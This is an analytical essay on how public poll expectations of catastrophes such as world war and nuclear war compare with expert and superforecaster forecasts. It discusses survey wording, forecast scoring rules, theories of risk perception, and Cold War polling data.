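# How much weight public expectations of catastrophe deserve against expert forecasts

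## Forecasts, polls and the meaning of weight

Pollsters regularly ask the public whether it expects a catastrophe such as a world war, a nuclear attack or, more recently, ruin caused by artificial intelligence. A third to a half of respondents, sometimes more, say they do. In May 2025, a YouGov poll found that 45% of Americans thought another world war was likely within five to ten years, though there has been none since 1945. Specialists and tested forecasters usually give much lower odds of such catastrophes.

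Eighty years without a world war are compatible with a real danger of one. If the chance were 1% every year, a peaceful period that long would still occur slightly less than half the time. But if the chance were 45% every decade, eight peaceful decades in a row would occur less than 1% of the time. Anyone who reads the poll as a 45% chance of war must therefore believe that the world is now far more dangerous than it was for most of those eighty years. Whether the respondents meant that depends on what YouGov asked them.

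### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

A lay expectation is what members of the general public say will happen, or how likely they say it is, usually in a poll. An expert forecast comes from people who work or publish in the relevant field, such as epidemiologists on pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists who earned the name through their accuracy on short-run questions in past forecasting tournaments, and they need no special knowledge of war or disease. Publications use these labels differently. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares AI systems with people, calls superforecasters "expert forecasters" in its summary, so readers may need to check who the experts are when a headline quotes them.

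In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, experts and superforecasters gave odds on two outcomes that people often confuse. One was a catastrophe, an event with very large loss of life, for which each study sets its own threshold. The XPT's threshold was more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that probably nothing in recorded history meets it, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people but took decades to do so. The Second World War killed roughly 3%, so a person can consistently expect a third world war and think a catastrophe in the XPT's sense improbable.

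Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans, which the XPT defined as a population below 5,000. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A headline that confuses the two terms therefore changes the experts' figure about threefold and the superforecasters' ninefold. Other terms in the field are even less precise. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review, notes that "existential risk" also covers an irrecoverable collapse that leaves survivors, and that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition.

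The base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per year or per decade. Two world wars began between 1900 and 2025, which gives a base rate of about 1.6% a year, or roughly 15% a decade. If the count starts in 1946, the base rate is zero. Neither figure is wrong, but the result depends heavily on the starting year.

### Worry, likelihood and probability

A poll's response format is the form in which respondents must answer, such as yes or no, a scale of worry, a percentage or "1 in X". It determines what the poll's percentages measure. Around the start of November 2025, YouGov asked 1,148 American adults about nuclear weapons without requiring them to estimate a probability. It found that 65% were very or somewhat concerned about personally experiencing a nuclear war. When asked about the next ten years, 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war,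 while 37% thought this not very or not at all likely.

People's worry about an event can depend more on how bad it would be than on how likely it is. Among Republicans in the YouGov sample, 58% were concerned about living through a nuclear war but only 37% thought one likely, so at least a fifth of them worried about something they would not call likely. Research on health threats also suggests that worry differs from judged likelihood. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* reports correlations of .29 to .66 among people's judged likelihood of harm, their worry about it and their gut sense of being vulnerable. Even at .66, one measure accounts for less than half of the variation in another.

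The worry people report also depends on the order of the questions. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, asked 1,352 people the same questions about risk in different random orders. When the probability questions came first, ratings of severity and feeling moved towards the probability ratings. The probability ratings did not change with the order. Part of a "65% are concerned" headline may therefore be an effect of the preceding question.

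The 46% is the share of people who picked a word, not a probability. If a hundred respondents all privately put the chance of nuclear war at 45%, and all use "likely" for anything above 50%, none of them will call it likely. If they all raise their estimate to 55%, all of them will, so a ten-point rise in belief moves the poll from 0% to 100%.

Very different beliefs could also produce YouGov's 46%. If 46 out of 100 people think the chance is 90% and the other 54 think it is 40%, the average belief is 63%. If the 46 use "likely" for a 20% risk that they regard as serious, and the other 54 think the risk is 1%, the average is just under 10%.

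The poll's verbal answers can be translated into probabilities, but the result depends on the values chosen. Researchers have collected such translations for decades, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pools older studies into a table of 115 phrases, in which "very likely" comes out at about 0.85, "fairly likely" at 0.66 and "not likely" at 0.21. If we give YouGov's 46% the value 0.66 and the 37% the value 0.21, and leave out the undecided, the average is, by coincidence, also 46%. If we instead give the doubters 0.02, a fair reading of "not at all likely", the average drops to 37%.

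The translations have some support. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that "likely", "unlikely" and their "very" forms have similar enough meanings across studies to be used in standard scales for doctors and intelligence analysts. But individuals vary a lot around these averages, as *Words or Numbers?* (2025) stresses, and official usage is also broad. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" for anything from 66% to 100%.

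An average drawn from everyday cases is also a poor guide to what a probability word means when it is applied to nuclear war. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) summarises experiments in which people read the same word as a lower number when the event was rarer and, with base rates held equal, as a higher number when the consequences were worse. A nuclear war is both rare and terrible, so the two effects work in opposite directions, and a reader cannot tell from the word alone which is stronger.

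Professionals also confuse shares of respondents with probabilities. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported early results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the AI progress scenario that best matched the world. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the report misstated as a 23% chance that the "rapid" scenario would be the best match.

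In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed how far a forecast of the panel's answer can differ from a forecast of progress itself. Someone might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it does not. She should then put the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" at 36%. The institute corrected its sentence to "23% of LEAP panelists will say" and maintained that its main findings stood. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

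A survey can ask respondents for a numerical probability. People may not have a number ready, and the one they give can be rough. But researchers can score numerical probabilities once enough events have or have not happened, which they can't do with worry or the word "likely."

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 20%, about a fifth occur. Calibration is desirable, but a well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a conclave of a hundred cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely winners from unlikely ones. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five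 front-runners and 0.5% to each of the rest, and one of the front-runners wins. Her forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of her 10% picks came true rather than one in ten, but it is clearly more useful.

The Brier score does better on this example. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Averaged over the hundred cardinals, the uniform forecaster scores 0.0099 and the one who gave front-runners higher probabilities scores 0.0085.

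The Brier score has a weakness when applied to rare events, and it matters a great deal when comparing the public with experts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% a year, and several forecasters each give a fixed probability every year.

| Stated probability | Score if nothing happens | Score if it happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
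| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.0180 |
| 46% | 0.2116 | 0.2916 | 0.2124 |

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains that the expected Brier penalty for a wrong forecast is the squared distance from the true probability, wherever on the scale the error falls. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 1%, a forecaster who says 10% exaggerates the danger tenfold, but this adds only (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.0081 per question to her average penalty. Saying 59% about a coin toss, or 1% when the truth is 10%, adds the same amount. Calling the 1% event impossible adds 0.0001. An estimate of 46% would score clearly worse, but the score hardly separates forecasts between zero and 10%, where most of the serious argument about catastrophes takes place.

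Luck also makes forecasters harder to compare. In each year without the event, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance beats one who gave it 10% by 0.0099 on the Brier score. A single occurrence cancels about seventeen years of that advantage.

The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, penalizes errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily than the Brier score does. It gives the tenfold exaggeration a penalty of about 0.071 a question, more than four times the penalty for giving a fair coin a 59% chance of heads. Saying 1% when the truth is 10% carries a penalty of about 0.14, so understating a danger is penalized about twice as much as overstating it by the same factor. Tournaments still often report Brier scores, though *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) records a recurring complaint from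 risk managers that standard scores may give too little weight to extremes.

A forecaster's good reputation is limited evidence of skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider a tournament with fifty coin-flip questions and fifty about events with a 5% chance, in which lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the coin flips averages about 0.125. One with no special knowledge of the rare events who is moderately good on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a related effect in the XPT's early results, where individual participants failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

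### Weight in belief and weight in policy

The weight of a source is how far its estimate moves the final estimate when someone combines sources. Suppose a reader puts the chance of some disaster at 2% and then sees a forecast of 10%. The forecast has a weight of zero if she stays at 2%, one if she adopts 10%, and one quarter if she settles on 4%. Combining estimates by a stated formula is called pooling, and there are several such formulas.

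Psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, gathered 129 datasets in which people made a numerical estimate, saw someone else's and could revise their own. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the estimates of advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards those of neutral advisers and 48% towards those of advisers who sounded good. The description mattered surprisingly little, since advisers who sounded poor still got two-thirds of the weight given to those who sounded good. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026) found that participants trusted their own judgment over an adviser's even when the two were equally accurate. The weight people usually give to advice is therefore a poor guide to how much a poll or an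 expert panel deserves.

So far, this section has considered how much weight a source deserves in forming a belief, which depends only on whether it makes the estimate more accurate. How much weight public opinion deserves in deciding policy is a separate question. The same YouGov survey on nuclear weapons found that 42% of Americans want Congress to approve any use of them, without exception, and that the public splits evenly, 39% to 39%, on dismantling the whole American arsenal. These answers are policy preferences rather than forecasts, so rejecting the 46% as an estimate of the odds gives an analyst no reason to disregard the 42% who want congressional approval.

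Some objections to a risk remain even when its probability is low. In the research that Meier and Song review, public support for regulating a hazard follows what psychologists call dread, which reflects the hazard's potential for disaster, whether people can control it, whether they chose it and whether its burdens fall fairly. Two people who both put the chance of nuclear war at 1 in 200 a year can disagree about all of these, and a government accountable to them has reason to listen even if neither has any expertise in nuclear weapons.

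Some preferences depend on beliefs about the odds, so the two can't be separated completely. A voter who wants to scrap the arsenal because she expects war within ten years might drop the demand if she came to believe the odds were 1 in 200. A voter who thinks no president should be able to launch alone would probably still think so at those odds. Pollsters seldom ask whether a respondent's preference depends on how likely she thinks war is.

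## Four views of what lay expectations are worth

Writers on risk disagree about what to do with a poll in which almost half the public expects a nuclear war. Some would set it aside and ask specialists. Others would count it as evidence, because large groups often judge well. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, would ask people with a record of accuracy, whatever their title. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, treats public fear largely as evidence of what people care about, which matters for policy even if it is a poor guide to the odds.

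### Deferring to experts

In The University of Chicago Magazine's *Calculated Risk* (1996), the policy scholar Howard Margolis says that a person who finds a lump in her chest goes to a doctor and doesn't think to "take a vote" of her friends. The argument for deferring to specialists on catastrophes too is that they understand how the harm would come about, for instance how a virus adapts to a new host. They also know how often the steps towards it have happened before, while most other people know what they have seen in the news.

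Margolis thought this ignorance was hard to correct. Drivers have experienced both the dangers and the benefits of driving, so they can absorb what an expert tells them about it, but nobody has felt a pesticide slightly raise the cancer rate. In such unfamiliar cases, he argued, people fall back on an intuition like "better safe than sorry", which feels so obviously right that they distrust any evidence against it.

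Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, described in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) how public alarm can also reinforce itself. Politicians notice that people worry about a hazard and pass strict rules against it. The press concludes from the rules that the hazard must be serious, and its readers worry more. A poll taken afterward would find more alarm than one taken before, though nobody had learned anything new about the hazard.

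Complete deference means that a reader who knows the expert forecast gives the poll no weight. This is right only if the public knows nothing relevant that the experts have missed, which is a stronger condition than the experts knowing more than the public. Someone who doubts that the public knows nothing extra can still mostly defer and give the poll a small weight.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends deference as a principle of government and would hand much of risk regulation to politically insulated experts. A review of his book *Risk and Reason* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he must show that the experts are right about risks, as well as that the public is wrong. The same objection can apply to forecasts. Even if the 46% of Americans who called a nuclear war likely are mistaken, a specialist who says 1% could also be wrong, since the truth could be 0.1% or 8%.

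### The public as a crowd

The journalist James Surowiecki argued the opposite in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), where he called "chasing the expert" a serious mistake. When students guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, one or two usually beat the group's average, but they are different students each time, so the average is the best guide over many rounds. The blog post *wisdom of crowds* quotes his explanation that each guess consists of information and error, and that when many diverse, independent people guess, the errors cancel out and leave the information.

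People who apply this argument to catastrophes add that specialists are not diverse or independent enough, because they have read the same literature and trained in the same departments, and some work for the industries or governments whose conduct they assess. The public includes these specialists but also many people with no professional stake in the answer. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, recall that British politicians in the early 1990s used expert predictions selectively to reassure a frightened public about eating beef from herds with "mad cow disease". The human deaths that followed were poorly predicted.

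Experts have also missed many large events. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock note that *The Economist*'s annual preview for 2011 contained no hint of the Arab uprisings, the Japanese earthquake and tsunami or the killing of Osama bin Laden. They knew of no other forecaster who had correctly predicted even one of the three. But these failures support trusting the public only if the public did better, and Gardner and Tetlock offer no sign that it did. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* provides somewhat stronger support. It describes tournaments in which social scientists predicted the social effects of Covid-19 no better than lay people.

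Surowiecki thought a crowd was wise only if it had diversity of opinion, independence, decentralization (so that people can draw on local knowledge) and a sound way of combining the answers. Of these, independence matters most for polls on catastrophe. Suppose a thousand people each estimate a probability and typically miss by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent and fall evenly on both sides of the true value, the average will typically miss by about 0.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of just 0.25, perhaps because everyone has watched the same news, the average will typically miss by about 10 points, and asking a million people would hardly reduce that error. Breyer's loop describes this kind of shared error.

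Small probabilities also leave more room to guess too high than too low. An estimate of a 1% risk can be at most one percentage point too low but up to 99 too high, whereas a guess at a jar of 800 beans can easily be 300 off in either direction. Even careless, independent errors would therefore pull the average estimate of a small risk upwards. The median, the middle answer when all are lined up in order, resists this pull better, though not if most people err in the same direction.

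The students could also see the jar, but whether ordinary people can see anything relevant to a catastrophe depends on its cause. Gardner and Tetlock imagine an Egyptian in 2011 deciding whether to join a protest that will be safe only if many others go. The outcome depended on millions of such decisions, and the people making them knew something about their own fears and intentions that no foreign analyst could know. Public opinion could carry similar information about riots or about whether people would obey a quarantine. It is harder to see what it could add about the reliability of missile warning systems.

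### Tested forecasters and base rates

Tetlock's scepticism about experts comes from a long study of about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Their average accuracy was barely better than chance. The better forecasters differed from the worse in how they thought, not in their qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock called one group hedgehogs, after an old line about the animal that knows one big thing. They applied a single favourite theory everywhere and often called events certain or impossible. The other group, the foxes, drew on many sources, doubted themselves and said "however" more often than "moreover". The foxes showed some foresight, but not much.

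Gardner and Tetlock concluded that knowledge improves political and economic forecasts only up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper. A doctorate or a professorship adds almost nothing beyond that. This finding does not justify trusting the public, since the typical poll respondent is not such a reader, and Gardner and Tetlock expressly reject "populist know-nothingism". Collins notes in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book, that Berkeley undergraduates did worse than the experts on Tetlock's questions.

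The positive side of this view is a method for finding and training good forecasters. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe how their team did this in tournaments that the US intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. They taught volunteers to start with base rates from several reference classes, or sets of similar past cases, and only then consider what was special about the case at hand. Volunteers also learned to average different estimates of the same event from polls, models or experts. Each year the team put the top 2% in elite groups and called them superforecasters. Their results should have slipped back towards the average the following year if they had just been lucky, but they stayed accurate across hundreds of questions.

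A forecaster trained this way might begin a question about world war with the base rate of 15% a decade since 1900 and the eighty years without a world war since 1945, then adjust for current tensions. She would also look at a poll, but would give it weight only if similar polls had improved forecasts before. Neither her credentials nor the number of respondents would matter.

It is unclear how far this method extends, because the volunteers showed their skill on questions that events settled during the tournaments. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that many important risks have no reference class, perhaps because the event has never occurred, and that a forecaster can then only state her degree of belief. Gardner and Tetlock make a similar point about weather forecasters, who are among the best calibrated professionals but lose their skill when forecasting more than about a week ahead.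 Nobody has scored superforecasters on extinction by 2100, though they may well be better than others at thinking about it.

### Fear as a judgment of values

Slovic's view, unlike the other three, is that the public is not mainly trying to forecast. "Perception of Risk" (*Science*, 1987) reviewed a decade of psychometric research, in which people rated many hazards on many scales, such as how new a hazard is or how much control exposed people have over it. Researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. In a study of 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, two factors accounted for most of the pattern in the ratings.

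Slovic called one of the two factors dread risk. It covers potential for disaster, lack of control, unfairness, deadliness and danger to future generations. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on it. The other factor, unknown risk, covers hazards that people regard as new, unobservable, poorly understood by science and slow to show their harm, such as many chemical technologies. Dread risk mattered most for people's attitudes. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people considered the hazard and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

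The best-known comparison with experts comes from a study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, published in full in 1985. They asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and community service club and 15 professional risk assessors to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Each person gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Annual deaths can account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings (a correlation of 0.92), but only 25% to 38% of the variation in the three lay groups' ratings (correlations of 0.50 to 0.62).

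Slovic had evidence against taking these figures as proof that the public doesn't know what kills people. When researchers asked lay people directly for the number of deaths a year, their answers somewhat resembled the technical estimates. But their ratings of "risk" differed from both the official death counts and their own estimates. The ratings therefore reflected something besides beliefs about deaths, and Slovic thought this included concerns that expert assessments typically leave out.

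Many of these concerns are reasonable. Suppose ladder accidents kill ten people every year, and some technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing all 10,000 residents of a town. Both cause ten deaths a year on average. Someone who would pay more to prevent the second may still understand the odds. She may think losing a whole town is worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or object that its residents never agreed to the danger.

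Death counts contain value judgments too. Slovic told Science News' *Risky Business* that "defining risk is thus an exercise in power", because the choice of measure can decide which hazard looks worse. One hazard might kill a hundred people who each had nine years left to live, while another kills twenty children who each had seventy. The first causes five times as many deaths, but the second destroys more years of life. An expert's knowledge of toxicology doesn't settle which measure to use, because that is a moral choice.

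If this view is right, public fear can be relevant to policy without changing the estimated probability. A government could accept the experts' estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the technology and still spend five times as much per expected death on it as on ladders, because its citizens consider such a disaster five times as bad. Fear is evidence about the odds only if people would be less afraid if the odds were lower. If they would dread nuclear war equally at 1 in 100 a year and at 1 in 10,000, their dread is no evidence for either figure.

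But the effort a dreaded risk deserves still depends on its probability. With the fivefold premium, a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths deserves as much effort as 50 ordinary deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it deserves as much as half a death. Somebody has to estimate that probability, because dread ratings don't measure it.

Dread and belief also can't be fully separated, because calling a technology potentially catastrophic is partly a prediction about what it could do. Slovic also argued that people treat some accidents as signals. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it had enormous costs for the industry because people took it as a sign that experts did not have the technology under control. People don't react this way to a train crash that kills dozens, because they already know what trains can do. When people change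 their expectations in response to a warning sign, they are making a forecast, which can be good or bad.

### The charge of misplaced effort

Sunstein and Margolis both reply that fear misdirects effort. Money and attention are limited, so a government that spends them on a small but frightening risk has less for a larger, duller one, and people die as a result. Sunstein attributes much of the fear to psychological and social mechanisms that make people overestimate risks. If he is right, a regulator who acts on that fear is acting on a factual mistake rather than a value.

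Margolis objected more directly to Slovic's idea that lay people and experts have different but equally valid conceptions of risk, which he considered a defence of public opinion rather than an explanation of it. His own explanation relied on "fungibility", his term for a readiness to weigh the costs and benefits of acting against those of not acting. He argued that the public often sees only one side. His example was Aspen, a former mining town in Colorado where residents learned that there was lead in the soil. At first they wanted the soil removed. Once they understood how much the clean-up would disrupt the town, they listened to scientists who said the lead was a minor risk, smaller than that from the heavy trucks that would carry it away.

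Aspen is good evidence that some fear gives way when people see both sides of a choice. It doesn't show that the residents' values were mistaken, since people who fear disruption more than lead are weighing things other than deaths. Margolis allowed for such feelings. He rejected formal cost-benefit analysis as a political remedy because most people hate to trade lives for dollars, and proposed instead that regulators show reasonable confidence that a measure will prevent more deaths than it causes. Krimsky (1997), reviewing Margolis's book *Dealing with Risk*, complains that Margolis spent too much effort on getting lay people to see risks as experts do. Krimsky thinks that experts need fungibility too, and that the public would come closer to the experts' views if it learned more about the scientific uncertainty behind their estimates.

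Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan answered Sunstein with a different account of where fear comes from. They argue that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their cultural outlook, such as their attitude to hierarchy or to individual freedom. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) hold that such outlooks pervade experts' views of risk as well as the public's. This makes popular fear harder to dismiss as a mistake, but also a worse guide to probability, because a belief that follows from a person's outlook would be the same whatever the actual danger. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) concede what may be the best defence of Sunstein's programme, that expert cost-benefit analysis could protect the law from a divisive politics in which each side uses regulation to endorse its own way of life.

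### Is there good evidence that experts judge risk better?

Both deference and Slovic's view assume that experts and the public judge risk differently, and deference also assumes that experts are more accurate. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine studies that compared the two groups and found little evidence for either assumption.

Only one of the nine studies, the one with 15 experts, had checked whose answers were closer to the truth. Wright and colleagues list its weaknesses. The researchers asked for ratings of "risk" without making clear that they would judge the answers against death rates, so the lay groups may have answered a different question. The hazards included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans, and probably no one was an expert on all of them. The experts also rated 26 of the 30 items higher than any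 lay group did, which does not fit the usual picture of calm experts and a fearful public. That may only be because the experts spread their ratings over a much wider range.

The other studies mostly found that experts saw less risk than the public, but the groups differed in more than expertise. Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, cite a study of the millennium bug in which 93% of the computer experts were men and 88% were highly educated, compared with 63% and 41% of the lay sample. Sex and education are both related to how people judge risk, so the gap in perceived risk can't be attributed to knowledge of computers alone.

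Two later studies tried to do better. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk*, asked life insurance underwriters and university students how often various conditions kill people. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures, but both groups put the hazards in roughly the right order and overestimated the chance of dying from them. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced Turkish military helicopter pilots with 28 trainees of the same sex, nationality and schooling. The pilots' ratings of 13 kinds of incident followed the true frequencies more closely, and the pilots rated several of the rarer incidents as less risky than the trainees did. Of these studies, this one provides the cleanest evidence that expertise helps, although the trainees were already taking flight safety courses and so weren't typical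 of the general public.

Wright and colleagues attribute such differences to "learnability", the extent to which a task gives people data and feedback they can use to improve. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained. An underwriter may not learn that she misjudged an applicant until he dies twenty years into his policy, and her training rewards her for agreeing with senior colleagues. They argue that experts may judge the size of a risk no better than anyone else when hazardous events happen rarely or never. Thomson and colleagues are more hopeful about expert judgment of rare events. The pilots had little direct experience of most accidents, but a committee investigated each one and sent its report to every unit. Investigations of false nuclear alarms or laboratory leaks might similarly teach specialists, though only about the early steps towards a catastrophe.

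Rowe and Wright's review weakens the case for deferring to experts, but it doesn't give more reason to trust the public. If nobody has shown that experts are more accurate, this may be because nobody has tested them properly or because both groups are equally inaccurate. Slovic's main finding, that lay people's ratings of risk differ from their own estimates of deaths, holds up better than his comparison with experts because it doesn't depend on the 15 experts' answers.

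### Where the views part

How much a poll should move an estimate depends on four disputed questions. One is whether the public has been less accurate than experts about events that have since happened or failed to happen. There is some evidence from wars, pandemics and terrorist attacks, and from the few occasions when both groups have answered the same questions. A clearly worse record would count heavily against the crowd view, but it would not by itself justify deferring to experts, because a simple base rate could still be more accurate than either group.

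The views also differ on whether poll answers express probabilities. Slovic's evidence comes from ratings of "risk" and applies most directly to polls that ask how worried people are. A respondent who says that a world war is likely within ten years has at least answered a question about likelihood. But if such answers still mostly express dread, averaging a thousand of them will give a precise measure of dread rather than an estimate of probability.

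Public expectations can deserve some weight even when they are less accurate than expert forecasts, provided the public has information that experts lack. The Egyptian protesters had such information. People who have learned about a danger only from news reports of expert opinion probably don't, and counting their answers alongside the experts' would count the same evidence twice.

The hardest disagreement is over whether experts are reliable about kinds of catastrophe that have not yet happened. They get little feedback on such forecasts, and precautions can remove even that. If a government heeds a warning of war and no war comes, nobody can tell whether the warning was right. Slovic's unknown-risk factor covers much the same hazards, those that are new and poorly understood, so the public's unease about them may partly be a sensible distrust of anyone who claims to know the odds. That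 distrust is a reason to treat an expert's 1% as possibly too high or too low, but it doesn't justify replacing it with the public's 46%.

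## Public expectations of world war since 1944

The longest record of public expectations of a catastrophe concerns world war. American pollsters began asking about a third world war in 1944, and the political scientist John Mueller later gathered some 200 of their results. The pollsters usually asked whether people expected the United States to fight in another world war within a stated period, which ranged from six months to fifty years.

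Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, used a regression to estimate the average for each deadline from 160 of these results, dated 1947 to 1963. On average, 15.4% of Americans expected a world war within six months, 21.7% within a year, 25.0% within two years, 39.4% within five and 61.5% within ten. No world war occurred in any of these periods, the last of which ended in 1973.

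The one-year answers failed most clearly, because they cover seventeen separate years. If the chance of a world war had been 22% every year, the probability of seventeen years without one would have been below 2%. The ten-year answers look worse but are harder to refute, because the periods overlap so much that they amount to fewer than three separate decades.

These figures are the shares of respondents who expected a world war. The probabilities that respondents themselves assigned to one may have been lower, but there is some evidence that they were also high. The psychologist Susan Fiske's review of four decades of such research, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), cites a 1954 study in which the average person put the chance of another world war at about even.

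### What moved the answers

To explain why the answers rose and fell, Mueller used a measure of international tension that William Gamson and Andre Modigliani had built from the front page of *The New York Times*. They scored how belligerent and how conciliatory the West and the Soviet bloc had been each day, giving more weight to stories with bigger headlines. The length of the deadline alone accounted for 70% of the variation among the polls, and adding the news scores and the Korean War raised this to 90%.

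Americans expected war more when the previous two months had brought a lot of belligerent news from either side, and Western belligerence in the last ten days raised their expectations further. Soviet conciliation lowered them only if it lasted for months. Unemployment had no effect on them. The Korean War added about 14 points beyond the effect of its headlines until Stalin's death in March 1953, and about 7 from then until the armistice that July.

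The National Opinion Research Center happened to be interviewing people in late November 1950, when Chinese troops entered the Korean War. The share who expected a world war within two years rose from 37% among people interviewed between 24 and 27 November to 58% among those interviewed in the next five days. The share who expected one within ten years rose from 73% to 82%, but such peaks soon faded.

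The public was probably right to become more worried, since the war between American and Chinese troops in Korea could have spread. But the public was reacting to news that anyone could read, so an analyst who had already taken it into account had little reason to raise her estimate again when the polls jumped.

By 1962, pollsters had almost stopped asking Americans how likely they thought a world war was, so there are virtually no data on their expectations during the Cuban missile crisis.

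### Education and the deadline

Mueller also grouped the answers by respondents' schooling, using 184 results from 1944 to 1965. The table gives his averages, excluding the Korean War period.

| Expect world war within | Grade school | High school | College |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| One year | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Two years | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| Five years | 42% | 34% | 26% |
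| Ten years | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Twenty-five years | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Fifty years | 61% | 68% | 65% |

People who had been to college were much less likely to expect a war soon, and they were right. Over ten years they were hardly less pessimistic than people who had left after grade school, and over fifty years they were slightly more pessimistic. Even the fifty-year periods had all ended by 2015 without a world war. Mueller concluded that the well-educated were about as fatalistic as everyone else but didn't think war was imminent.

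The Korean War raised expectations of world war more among the college group (19 points) than among the grade-school group (13 points). The college group did seem to have a longer memory, because events more than four months old still affected its answers but had little effect on the grade-school group's.

Feedback may explain the pattern in the table. People who expect a war within a year soon find out if they were wrong, but finding out whether a ten-year forecast was wrong takes a good part of a career. Mueller didn't test this explanation, but it fits the argument of Wright and colleagues that experts judge well only where they can learn from results. If it is right, being well informed helps less with distant forecasts, which are the ones people most want from experts.

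Extending the deadline beyond ten years also changed the answers surprisingly little. Among the college-educated, 51% expected a war within ten years and 53% within twenty-five. Most people apparently had a view on whether a world war was coming that didn't depend on which of these deadlines they were given.

### The effect of the wording

In the mid-1940s the Roper Poll asked whether there would probably be another big war in the next 25 to 30 years or whether there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it". Fewer people chose war in that period than expected it within ten years when pollsters asked the usual question. In late 1959 Gallup showed people a list of possible developments over the next twenty years. Fewer people picked an atomic war between Russia and America than expected a world war within five years when asked the usual question.

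Changing even one word of a survey question could affect the answers. In a 1976 survey, 57% of one half of the sample expected the United States to fight in a "war" within ten years, while 43% of the other half, whose question used the words "world war", expected one.

Mueller called it "clearly meaningless" to treat the polls as a precise count of the people who thought a world war was imminent. He thought changes over time were meaningful as long as the question's wording stayed the same. He noticed that people who expected war tended to expect an economic depression too, which suggests the answers partly reflect temperament.

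This sensitivity to wording makes the public's record less bad but also less useful. Fewer people, perhaps far fewer than 62%, might have said they expected war within ten years if pollsters had offered a more hopeful alternative. Neither that question nor Roper's measured a probability. A person who thinks the chance of war is 40% can truthfully say there is a fairly good chance of avoiding it.

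### From the 1980s to 2026

Gallup later asked for a probability. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993). By 1989 the share was 29%. The average estimate was therefore at least 26% in 1983 and 14.5% in 1989, even if everyone in these groups meant exactly 50% and everyone else meant zero. No world war occurred within ten years of either poll. As in the 1950s, the estimates look too high, but they moved in the right direction, falling as the Cold War wound down.

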